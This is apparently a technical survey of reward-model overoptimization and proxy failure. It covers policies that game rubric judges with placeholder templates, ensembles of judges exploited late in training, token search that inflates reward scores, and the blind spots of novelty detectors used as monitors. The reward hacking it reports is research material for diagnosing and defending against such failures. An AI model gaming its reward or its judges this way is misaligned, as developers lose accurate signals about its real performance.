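Later projects extended ensembles to training without reference answers, where language models judge the work. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) pools answers from several policies so that the mistakes of any one of them count for less. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried a group of evaluators in place of one. The reward became smoother, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had apparently learned to produce answers that the whole group scored too highly.

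Such groups contain less variety than their size suggests. In one audit by Afrin and Shihab, four judges counted as about 1.5 independent ones, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models counted as about two. Afrin and Shihab also used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, from a weak model that was right about 3% of the time. Single judges picked a right answer for about 7% of problems, the average of all five did so for 10%, and a perfect selector would have done so for 37%. Averaging reduced the overestimate of the winning answer by about 0.11, on a scale where a right answer counts as 1. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked reliably better answers than the plain average.

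Agreement between judges can't show that their common error is small. To prove this, Afrin and Shihab add an arbitrary amount h to an answer's true value and subtract h from every judge's error on it. Every score stays the same, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether an answer is excellent or all the judges overrate it.

An outside standard is therefore necessary, but its errors look the same as errors the judges share. If a gold model scores an answer too low, every judge appears to overrate it. The estimate of 1.5 effective judges may be too low for this reason. Two candidate gold models tended to rank answers in opposite orders on open-ended prompts, with a correlation of −0.21. On problems with checkable answers, their correlation was 0.42.

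### What a policy exploited in a rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, the gold score on medical questions fell after about step 240 while the proxy score rose to 72%. The study looked more closely at what the policy exploited. During training, GPT-4o-mini checked the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers against the criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to 1,000 questions not used in training. The gold score averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, down from its peak of 31.2%.

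*Rubric Dropout* reports that at step 600, the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected 41.5% of the criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. Selection on symmetric noise also leaves mostly overestimates, so this imbalance alone doesn't prove that the errors were systematic. Stronger evidence is that the proxy score kept rising on new questions with new criteria. A lucky score on a training question can't raise the score on a question the policy has never seen, so the training judge must have been rewarding some general habit.

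Late answers habitually filled in templates. They were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In a parallel run on science questions, every late answer reached the length limit.

The study's remedy, which leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, supports this diagnosis. It adds random variation to the reward, but before the training method rescales the rewards, the expected difference in reward between answers changes only by a constant factor. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the late gold score by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 on science questions. If random variation were the main problem, adding more should have lowered the score.

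The researchers suggest that a template no longer earns credit reliably when the criterion it satisfies is often missing. Leaving out near-duplicate criteria together helped by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, which is consistent with templates otherwise earning credit from the remaining duplicate. The researchers consider the mechanism unproven, and nearly every result comes from a single training run. The gold judge's errors might also change as the policy changes, which could distort the curve.

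Even a perfect judge would not correct a flawed rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe another rubric experiment, in which the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% under a weak judge but showed no such trend under a strong one. Judges who didn't see the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. An ensemble of judges using the same rubric would share its errors, however different the judges were.

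### A test that would separate the explanations

These results suggest that random errors matter most in small pools of answers, and systematic errors matter most in long training runs. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure both kinds of error in the same winning answers. They could select answers with one proxy, rescore them with proxies that had different pretraining and learned from separately labeled comparisons, and then score them with the gold reward. The drop from the first score to the second is the error specific to the selecting proxy. The gap between the second score and the gold reward is the error the proxies share.

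Rescoring alone would not be enough, because an error that disappears on rescoring could come from unfamiliar answers rather than from luck among ordinary ones. Where training data are scarce, the random seed may determine how a reward model extrapolates. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models' rankings of answers diverged as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the models' pretraining differed.

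The researchers would need to group the winners by how unfamiliar they were to the selecting proxy, using answers of similar length, and compare the two parts of the error within each group. They would also need pools large enough for true value to fall. In the rescoring experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, average scores were still rising at the largest n.

If true value falls while the winners are still mostly familiar, and rescoring removes most of their overestimate, the noise view is right about that proxy. If the overestimate remains after rescoring mainly among unfamiliar winners, the extremal view is right. If it remains just as large among familiar winners, the likely cause is a bias the proxy had before optimization, such as the one towards length.

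## How far different optimizers move from familiar inputs

The optimizer partly determines how unfamiliar the winning answers are. A flaw that affects one answer in a billion won't matter to someone who samples a hundred answers, but a search that edits its input directly may find it quickly. Some of the disagreement between the three views may therefore come from people having different optimizers in mind.

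### What sampling can reach

If a type of answer has probability p under the base policy, the chance that it appears at least once among n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 1,000, the chance of drawing a type at least once is 63% if its probability is 1 in 1,000, 9.5% if it is 1 in 10,000, and 0.1% if it is 1 in a million. For a 95% chance of drawing a type with probability p, n has to be about 3/p. Best-of-n therefore rarely samples a type much rarer than 1 in n, however highly the proxy would score it.

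The same arithmetic gives another reason to expect the winning answer to be familiar when the reward model was trained on answers from the same base policy. For any given type of answer, the chance that 100,000 training answers lack it but 1,000 new draws include it is at most 0.4%. The chance that the new draws include at least one unfamiliar type can be higher, because there may be many such types.

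### How reinforcement learning gets further

Reinforcement learning escapes this limit by changing the distribution it samples from. Suppose the base policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, their lengths are normally distributed, and the reward model favors longer answers. The longest of 1,000 draws averages about 360 words. A 500-word answer is six standard deviations above the mean, so the base policy writes one that long about once in a billion tries. But if each training update raises the average by 10 words, the average answer reaches 500 words after 30 updates, even if the policy never samples an answer that is unusual under its current distribution.

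This works only if partial steps toward exploiting the flaw also raise the score. A bonus for every extra word, for instance, rewards each small step. If a password earns a high score only when complete, the policy would not discover it until it happened to write the whole password.

Developers often restrain the drift by subtracting a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that its effect depends on the tails of the proxy score. Take a policy that copies the base policy except that it writes answers scoring about t with frequency c/t, which raises the average score by about c. If the base policy writes such answers with probability q, the KL cost is about

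(c/t) · log((c/t) / q)

If q falls as 1/t³, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the average score rises by 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If q falls like the tail of a normal distribution, the logarithm grows like t²/2, and the KL divergence keeps rising.

If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can stay within a very strict KL limit and still occasionally write something bizarre. Its average score can be enormous while its true value V is, on average, no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow. They also proved that if V and the error are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises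 the optimal policy's average V without limit.

### Searching for tokens directly

Some optimizers don't sample from the base policy at all. Kwa and colleagues ran a search algorithm called Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which changes the tokens of a string to raise its score, against the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The best string scored about 2.2, while ordinary answers from Llama 7B-chat averaged about −0.33. (The paper prints the average as +0.33, but its calculations work only with a minus sign.)

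The string had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the Llama model, or one chance in 10⁵⁸², so sampling would never find it in practice. The geometric mean probability across its 133 tokens was about 1 in 24,000.

Kwa and colleagues calculated that a policy that wrote this remote string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy but would raise the average score by only 0.026. Best-of-n would reach the same divergence with about 1.7 million draws. If the scores were roughly normal, the highest-scoring draw would average about five standard deviations above the mean.

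An input can therefore be extremely unfamiliar without having a greatly inflated score. The search ran for only 1,000 iterations, and a better algorithm might have found more inflated scores. But the result is evidence that not every optimizer free to leave familiar text will immediately find huge false rewards.

### Searching a fitted model for a better design

Direct search is common in engineering, where the inputs are proteins, materials or robot shapes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review the usual set-up. An engineer has a fixed dataset of designs and their measured values, and trains a neural network f̂, called a surrogate, to predict value from design. The engineer then improves a design x by repeatedly moving it uphill:

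x_{t+1} = x_t + η∇f̂(x_t)

Here η is the step size and ∇f̂ is the gradient, the direction in which the predicted value rises fastest. The surrogate's prediction is the proxy U, and nobody measures the true value V until the search ends.

Valid designs often occupy a narrow region of a high-dimensional space, as Kolli (2023) explains in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Data from inside that region provide little information about slopes that lead out of it, so gradient search tends to leave the data. For example, if every design in the dataset has x₂ = 0, the rules f̂ = x₁ and f̂ = x₁ + 5x₂ fit equally well. Gradient ascent on the second rule moves five times as far in the untested direction, x₂, as in the tested one, x₁.

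Each step also starts where the last one ended, so errors accumulate. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the surrogate's gradients became much less accurate when it was trained on only a small part of an 8,000-point dataset.

*HFORD* (2026) describes an example from the design of inductive components for chips. The search finds a design that the surrogate model predicts will be almost exactly on target, but a physics simulation shows a large miss, even though the surrogate was accurate on held-out designs. The simulated curve looks like the predicted one, but its peak is shifted far enough to miss the target.

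### Proteins with up to 50 mutations

In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (2023), Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues tested how far such a search can go before it fails. They used models trained on single and double mutants of GB1, a small antibody-binding protein. For each of eight models, they searched for the best variants with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations, then made 41 designs at each distance and tested them in yeast.

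Most designs with 5 or 10 mutations worked, but the success rate fell sharply beyond that. A linear model and a simple neural network did best, and nearly all of their designs with 5 or 10 mutations bound antibodies more strongly than the natural protein. The most distant design that still worked had 20 mutations and bound much more weakly. Some complex networks designed proteins that seemed to fold properly even with 50 mutations but no longer bound anything.

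Ten mutations is five times as many as in the training data, so moving beyond that data did not by itself cause failure. The failures at 50 mutations are hard to interpret, because working proteins may be so rare at that distance that even optimizing a good proxy would rarely find one, and because the researchers, not the optimizer, chose the number of mutations.

They also trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting values. The networks' predictions agreed closely within two mutations of the natural protein, but farther away they diverged and became implausibly extreme. An ensemble that took the median of their predictions did about as well as the simple models at 5 and 10 mutations, where the individual networks had done worse. Much of the error at those distances was apparently specific to each network. This noise grew with distance from the data, so noise and unfamiliarity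 were not separate causes of error here.

### Is mismatch the dominant error?

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several theoretical results showing that poor coverage can make a search fail even without noise. One result concerns a class of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. A model can learn to predict these values accurately on average, and an optimizer that can query the function finds the minimum quickly. But no algorithm that has only a reasonable number of random samples can guarantee a result closer than about 0.5 to the minimum. The samples give exact values but don't reveal the hidden grouping of variables that determines where the minimum is.

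Qian and colleagues then prove that, for some problems, a surrogate needs to be accurate only on the inputs that the optimizer evaluates. Suppose a greedy algorithm chooses 10 items to cover as much as possible, adding whichever item increases coverage most at each step. With exact values, the algorithm achieves at least 65% of the best possible coverage. If the surrogate is within 1% of the truth for every set that the algorithm evaluates, the guarantee falls to 59%, and if it is within 10%, the guarantee falls to 30%.

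This condition depends on the path the optimizer takes on the fitted surrogate, including the surrogate's errors, so checking it requires considering both the surrogate and the optimizer. The same surrogate may be safe with one optimizer and unsafe with another.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make a broader claim. They name the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error. Their theorem bounds the ranking error, which is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random near-optimal design below a random worse one. If the loss for each pair lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

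ranking error ≤ training error + 2 · complexity + 3√(log(1/δ) / 2m) + Δ

Here m is the number of training designs, and complexity measures how easily this family of models can fit random labels. The mismatch term Δ is the largest difference, over all models in the family, between average loss on the target pairs and average loss on the training pairs.

If we also assume that a small change to a design changes a smoothed version of the loss only slightly, then Δ is at most a constant times the distance the training designs would have to move to match the target designs. The guarantee is then weak when the training designs are far from every near-optimal design, even if the dataset is large.

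More data of the same kind reduces the sample-size term but not the mismatch, which is therefore a plausible cause of error when the dataset is large. But the theorem gives an upper bound, and Lyu and colleagues did not measure how much each term contributed to the actual error. Ranking error is also an average over random pairs, so it can be tiny even when the search selects a badly overrated design.

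Their tests give more support to the claim that distance matters than to the claim that it matters most. When they trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs for a two-dimensional test function with three equally good peaks, ranking error rose with distance from the data. Their method concentrates training on separating the best designs from the rest. It had the best average rank of the seven methods compared on five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard benchmark. In one task, the search for DNA sequences that bind to a protein, its best proposal scored 0.99, while the best design in the training data scored 0.44. Searches that leave the data can evidently succeed, but the benchmark counts only the best of 128 proposals, so its scores don't show how many of the others failed.

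### The ranking argument

*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) argues that inaccurate values matter less than people assume. If U is any strictly increasing function of V, the design with the highest U also has the highest V, however large the errors are. Only errors that change the order of the candidates can make the search pick a worse design.

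Tan and colleagues trained five kinds of surrogate with eight seeds each and tested them on high-scoring designs excluded from the training data. Squared error on these designs hardly predicted the quality of the final design, with rank correlations of 0.23 on a robot task and −0.24 on the DNA task. They also measured how well each surrogate's top k designs matched the true top k, averaged over all k. This measure had correlations of 0.64 and 0.52 with final design quality.

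The ranking argument conflicts less with the mismatch claim than it seems to. Tan and colleagues measured both kinds of error on designs outside the training distribution, and they agree that the search moves toward such designs. Their result suggests that unfamiliar designs cause trouble when the surrogate ranks them in the wrong order, and that a large error is harmless if it is the same for all of them.

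But their measure could miss a surrogate that overrates all remote designs by the same amount. Such a surrogate would rank them correctly among themselves but could still place mediocre remote designs above better familiar ones. A test that uses only remote, high-scoring designs would not detect this.

### Choosing from a fixed list

In the opposite case, the optimizer chooses from a fixed list of candidates, each already measured with some noise. It can't choose anything outside the list and no model has to extrapolate, so only the winner's curse can occur.

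*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests many product changes in online experiments and launches those with high measured benefits. On average, these measurements overstate the true benefits. The paper's correction shrinks moderate estimates but hardly changes extreme ones. If the standard error and the typical size of true effects are both 1, an estimate of 2 becomes 1.1, but an estimate of 10 becomes 9.6. This makes sense when the standard error is known, because chance almost never produces an error ten times that size. A reward model provides no such standard error for its scores, so an extreme score is much harder to trust.

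Overestimating the winner is also different from picking the wrong one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) defines regret as the loss from picking the wrong one. In its simulations, picking the treatment with the highest raw average kept regret lowest whenever the treatments differed, even when other methods estimated the winner's value better.

Noise can still do harm in individual cases. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examined the tuning of hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training a model. A tuning run tries many settings, measures each resulting model on validation data and keeps the setting that scores best. In about 60% of runs, the final setting did at least as well on separate test data as every setting that had led earlier in the run. In about 10%, it did worse than the default or the first setting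 tried. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning offered almost no gain.

The damage varied between the reanalyzed datasets, from almost none in one to more than 15% of runs in two others. The test scores were also noisy, so some earlier settings only appeared better. The results are compatible with the theory of equal noise, which rules out a decline in average true value but not a bad outcome in a single run.

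### Fixed lists scored by a model

If a model supplies the scores, a fixed list no longer guarantees that luck is the only source of error. Ma and Zhao (*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, 2026) used lists with complete measurements for 1,728 hyperparameter settings and 15,625 neural network architectures. They trained surrogates on small samples from these lists and had each surrogate pick its highest-scoring candidate from pools of up to 1,000. They counted a failure when the surrogate overestimated its pick by more than a set tolerance.

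For unbiased errors with light tails, the winner's average overestimate is provably at most 2σ√(ln N), where σ measures the spread of the errors and N is the pool size. In practice, error patterns varied. Two surrogates trained by the same recipe overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance, but in pools of 1,000, one never failed and the other always did.

A linear surrogate for the architectures failed in 95% of pools of 100, even when its training data were a representative sample of the list. This looks like Manheim and Garrabrant's first route to extremal failure, in which the model is too simple at the extremes. The failures occurred without any search beyond the list, which supports the third view's claim that such failures can come from rare but reachable candidates.

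Stronger selection does not always fail, as one drug discovery study shows. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* used a program that scores how well molecules fit a protein, first on a library of 7 million molecules and then on one of 2.6 billion. The larger library yielded more potent molecules, and a higher share of its top-scoring candidates worked in laboratory tests. The study tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but results did not collapse when the library grew about 370-fold.

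### Measurements that could settle disputed cases

The evidence suggests that different optimizers lead to different failures. When an optimizer chooses among candidates that have already been measured, the only failure left is picking one that scored well by luck. Best-of-n with a modest pool mostly exposes lucky scores and flaws in answers that the base policy already writes occasionally. Reinforcement learning favors flaws that a policy can exploit a little more with each update, and direct search is the most likely to end at inputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. The linear surrogate and the token search show that these are only tendencies.

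To test whether a proxy fails under a particular optimizer, Ma and Zhao recommend measuring only the winners, the candidates the optimizer selects. If the proxy badly overrates a fraction p of random candidates, the chance that the winner of a pool of N is one of them can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% in pools of 100 by checking random candidates would therefore require showing that p is below about 1 in 10,000, which takes around 30,000 measurements without a failure. Drawing pools and measuring each winner takes about 300. In their experiments, a related check on winners had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the loss from the surrogate's choices, compared with only 0.33 to 0.80 for R², the usual measure of accuracy.

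Measuring the winners shows that the proxy failed but not why. Researchers could also measure unselected candidates that are equally far from the proxy's training data. If the proxy overrates these as much as it does the winners, unfamiliarity is the better explanation. If it scores them correctly on average and overrates only the winners, the optimizer has selected candidates that the proxy overrated by chance.

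The errors might also average zero but grow with distance from familiar inputs, as the disagreement among the 100 protein networks suggests. Unfamiliarity would then cause the uneven noise, and the noise view and the extremal view would describe the same failure.

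## Which failures an input-novelty detector can flag in principle

A detector that sees only the input can give some warning that the selected answer is bad, but only if errors are related to how unusual the input is. Among the protein networks, for example, errors seemed to grow with distance from familiar inputs. A short calculation shows how much the detector's usefulness depends on where the errors are.

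### Three places the errors can be

Any novelty detector with a fixed threshold can be described by the set A of answers it flags. Let a be the false-alarm rate, which is the share of the base policy's answers, before any selection, that fall in A. Engineers usually choose this rate in advance, for example by setting the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of base samples.

How often the detector flags the winner of n draws depends only on how A relates to the score. Let a(u) be the share of flagged answers among base answers at score quantile u. The winner's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

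P(winner in A) = ∫₀¹ a(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, nearly all the weight moves to quantiles close to 1, so the flag rate approaches the share of the very highest-scoring answers that are flagged.

Suppose that true value and error are jointly independent of membership in A. Then the score is also independent of membership in A, so a(u) equals a at every quantile and the integral is a. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore flags 1% of winners, whether n is 1 or a million. It flags them at random, even if the winners are badly overrated and the errors are heavy-tailed.

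Now suppose that large positive errors are concentrated in A. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer scoring above t is in A are

a/(1 − a) · P(U > t | A) / P(U > t | not A)

If the ratio of the two probabilities grows without limit as t rises, the flag rate tends to 1. For example, let scores be standard normal, except that the proxy adds 2 points to every answer in A. With a = 1%, 54% of the answers above 3 are in A, and 88% of those above 4. Larger errors in A don't guarantee this, however. If scores had exponential tails, falling as e⁻ᵗ, the same bonus would multiply the odds of an answer being in A by e², or 7.4, at every high threshold, and the flag rate would level off at 7%.

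The earlier mixture, in which 1% of candidates had very noisy scores, can fit either case. A detector that flagged exactly the noisy candidates would flag 3% of winners at n = 10 and 84% at n = 1,000. A detector that flagged 1% of candidates unrelated to the noise would flag 1% of winners at every n.

When the large errors are on familiar answers, the detector flags winners less often than random samples. Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers contain a stock phrase, and the reward model overrates the phrase so much that any answer with it beats any answer without it. The detector never flags answers with the phrase because the phrase is common. A flagged answer can win only if none of the n draws contains the phrase, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. If the scores are otherwise unrelated to A, the flag rate is 0.2% at n = 16 and about 0.001% at n = 64, compared with 1% for random samples. An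 engineer who watched only the flag rate would think the outputs were becoming safer as more of them contained the overrated phrase.

### The ceiling for best-of-n

Best-of-n can't return a flagged answer unless at least one of the n draws is in A. So the share of winners that a detector flags is at most

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

| n | a = 0.1% | a = 1% | a = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 4% | 19% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 15% | 56% |
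| 64 | 6% | 47% | 96% |
| 512 | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With n = 16 and a 1% false-alarm rate, at least 85% of winners pass, however good the detector is. If 40% of the winners were bad, the detector could catch at most 37% of the bad ones.

This ceiling matters less for rare traps. A type of answer that the base policy writes once in 1,000 tries can win at most 1.6% of pools of 16, and a detector could catch every case if the 1% of answers it flags included that type. The ceiling is an obstacle when mild selection already fails often. But if 40% of the winners at n = 16 are bad, bad answers must make up at least 3% of what the base policy writes, so they are not very unusual for that policy.

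A detector can reach the ceiling without being useful. Zhang and Wischik argue that the principled way to tell two distributions apart is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an input under one distribution divided by its probability under the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate. For best-of-n winners against base samples, the ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which rises with u. The most powerful detector of winners therefore flags the top 1% of scores, and it reaches the ceiling exactly. This counts as a rule about inputs, since a fixed reward model computes its score from the text. But it flags excellent winners as readily as overrated ones, so a high flag rate among winners is evidence of unfamiliarity only if the detector isn't indirectly measuring the score.

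Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because the policy can learn to write only flagged answers. With a = 1%, that requires a KL divergence of at least log 100, or 4.6 nats, which many training runs exceed.

The ceiling also changes if the engineer builds the detector on the reward model's training data and sets the threshold to flag 1% of that data. If this detector flags a share b of the base policy's answers, the ceiling is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, and the 1% setting doesn't limit b. If a different model wrote the training answers, b might be 30%, and the ceiling at n = 16 would be 99.7%. If the training data cover everything the policy writes, b may be close to zero, and the detector will flag hardly any winners.

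The baseline also changes, because this detector flags winners at rate b rather than 1% when errors are unrelated to novelty. An engineer who compared 30% with the nominal 1% would wrongly conclude that selection had favored unfamiliar answers, when the policy was already writing them before selection. The right comparison is with the flag rate for unselected answers from the same policy to the same prompts.

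### What a flag means

The formula for the flag rate contains the score and the set A, but not the true value V. A flag means that the answer is unlike the reference set, and what that implies depends on the size of the proxy's error.

| | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | A flag is a false alarm, and acting on it wastes a good score | The detector rarely flags it, so a lucky score or a common bias gets through |
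| Unfamiliar answer | The flag is right about the novelty, but the score was sound | The flag catches an extremal failure |

The string that the token search found was very unfamiliar, but its score was not greatly inflated. Sometimes unfamiliarity causes no error at all. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) describes a forecaster that predicts y from x, where both are standard normal with a correlation of ½, so the best prediction is x/2. The centre of the data then jumps from (0, 0) to (20, 10). Every new x is far outside the original data, but x/2 is still the best prediction, and the forecaster's intervals stay valid without widening. If the centre instead moves only to (2, 2), predictions are too low by 1 on average and the intervals fail. A detector that flagged the most extreme 1% of the original x values would flag essentially everything after the harmless jump but only 28%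 after the harmful one.

Szabadváry studies the opposite blind spot. A monitor that checks how well each y fits its prediction detected the jump to (2, 2) with overwhelming confidence but did not detect the jump to (20, 10). That monitor measured something closer to what a user of the predictions cares about, but it required y values.

### When the world changes and the inputs don't

A familiar answer can also develop a large error over time. Suppose a reward model learned to give higher scores to answers that name the current holder of some office, and then an election replaces that person. If the questions, the policy's answers and the reward model's scores all stay the same, the detector's flag rate does not change, even though the highest-scoring answers are now wrong.

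No novelty detector can flag a change that leaves the distribution of inputs the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic a monitor computes from inputs alone has a distribution that depends only on the distribution of inputs. When the researchers simulated such changes in two domains, none of their label-free measures moved. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a partial exception. If the change is gradual and the inputs shift along the way, it may be possible to follow the drift through its intermediate stages, even when the inputs end up looking as they did at the start.

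Oda (2026) tested this in *What Changed?* on artificial streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through. In some streams the rule linking inputs to labels changed, and in others only the inputs changed. A detector that trained a classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones flagged the input changes within 1,000 examples but missed every rule change. Oda's own monitor also used labels, and it detected both kinds of change with no false alarms in 40 runs, usually after 500 to 1,650 examples. When the labels arrived 1,000 examples late, it detected the rule changes 1,000 examples later.

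In one stream with such a change, a model that was never retrained averaged 60% accuracy, compared with 86% for one retrained when Oda's monitor signaled. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. So an engineer who retrained only when a novelty detector raised an alarm would use labels for little gain when the inputs changed, and would not retrain after the change that lowered accuracy.

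### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Most research on novelty detection concerns image classifiers, where researchers can check each prediction against a known label. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated finding wrong predictions and finding unfamiliar inputs as separate problems, but tried the same simple signal on both, the probability the classifier gives to its top choice. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks, for example, a random right prediction above a random wrong one (50% for guessing).

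A signal that is good at finding errors can still be poor at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. With one set of small photographs, the signal scored 93% at finding errors and 95% at recognizing pictures from a different collection. But for a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on newspaper text, it scored 96% at finding errors and only 61% at recognizing text from weblogs. The weblog text was unusually similar to the newspaper text, just as the outputs of a policy that has drifted only slightly are similar to its earlier ones.

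Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured what a perfect novelty detector would achieve. They paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained kinds of object that the classifier had never learned, three contained blurred, pixelated or brightened versions of familiar images, and three contained adversarial images, altered slightly to fool a classifier. With two networks, that made 54 tests. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a detector that flagged all the unfamiliar images and no others.

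This ideal detector missed many of the classifier's mistakes. Even with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the mistakes in most tests, and it missed more with altered or adversarial images. Every mistake it missed was on a familiar image. It also flagged many altered images that the classifier had labeled correctly. At one level of added brightness, for instance, a network's accuracy fell by about 13 points but stayed above 80%.

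The 7% figure depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier gets 7.5% of familiar images wrong and, necessarily, every image of a new kind of object. A perfect novelty detector catches 93% of the mistakes if half the images are new, but only 12% if one in 100 is. For the same reason, a detector applied to a proxy will look far better on a policy that has drifted a long way than on best-of-16.

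Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors. The detectors ranked differently on finding unfamiliar images than on finding mistakes, so a standard novelty benchmark may lead an engineer to pick the wrong one. Leaving training images that the classifier gets wrong out of the reference set helped slightly. With one detector, this raised the share of mistakes caught from 75% to 77% without more false alarms.

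### Why real detectors fall short of the ideal

Li and colleagues argue that common detectors don't measure novelty. Many use a network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its output, and flag an input whose features are far from those of the training data. But a network learns only the features it needs for its task. Li and colleagues trained a network that told airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and feature distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

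To find out how much of this problem a better distance measure could solve, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector can't be trained this way without knowing in advance what kind of novelty to expect. On a hard set of unfamiliar images, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect, even with features from a very large network trained on internet images. Using only the most informative features improved an ordinary detector by more than 10 points on average, but the features that helped with one kind of novelty made detection worse for others.

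Other detectors flag inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence. Li and colleagues tested these with 14 networks, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images, because the networks labeled them with high confidence. The networks also had low confidence on photographs from the familiar dataset that showed several objects. Results were worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where such detectors accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

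Some popular remedies can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles and related methods estimate how uncertain a model is because its training data are limited. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist, and in one of the experiments by Li and colleagues, detection got worse as the training set grew. Among models that estimate the probability of an input directly, several that fitted the familiar data better were worse at recognizing unfamiliar data.

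The two critiques have different goals. Guérin and colleagues want to detect mistakes and argue that novelty is a poor substitute, while Li and colleagues object to using confidence to detect novelty. A confidence signal could be bad at detecting novelty and still be useful for detecting mistakes. For a reward model, though, the argument about features is more worrying. If the model never learned to represent some trick because its training comparisons didn't require it, any detector built on its features may classify an answer that uses the trick as ordinary.

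### Rejecting for ambiguity and rejecting for novelty

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to answer. A model should reject an input for novelty if the input is too unlike the training examples. It should reject an input for ambiguity if it can't recover the right relationship there despite having seen plenty of similar examples, either because the outcome varies between similar inputs or because the model is too simple to fit the true pattern. More data of the same kind won't fix either cause of ambiguity.

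A filter applied to the input before the model makes a prediction typically rejects only for novelty, because all it can do is compare the input with the training set. Rejecting for ambiguity requires some information about the prediction, such as the model's confidence.

Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show how one procedure can distinguish ambiguous answers from novel ones. Suppose the possible labels are "good" and "bad". For a new answer, the procedure tries each label and calculates what share of the known examples would be at least as strange as the answer with that label. It keeps every label whose share exceeds a chosen level, say 5%. If the shares are 40% and 1%, it keeps only the first label and predicts it. If they are 40% and 30%, it keeps both, and the answer is ambiguous. If they are 2% and 1%, it keeps neither, and the answer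 is novel.

When new examples come from the same distribution as the known ones, the procedure's set of labels omits the true label 5% of the time. An empty set always omits it, so at most 5% of familiar answers can be flagged as "novel". This 5% level is therefore an upper limit on the false-alarm rate a.

Rejection for novelty roughly corresponds to extremal Goodhart, and rejection for ambiguity is closer to regressional Goodhart, where familiar answers get high scores by luck. The match isn't exact, because a reward model trained on thousands of long answers can confidently score longer answers too high without triggering either kind of rejection.

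Using confidence and novelty signals together helps, but mostly when the novelty is obvious. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave an image classifier separate thresholds for confidence and for novelty. They scored each combination by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if the system accepts most of the correct predictions and little else. When the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, such as handwritten digits among photographs, the best novelty signal raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2. When they were similar photographs of other objects, the best gain was from 67.4 to 67.7. Both gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best thresholds for each test set.

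### What can expose a lucky score

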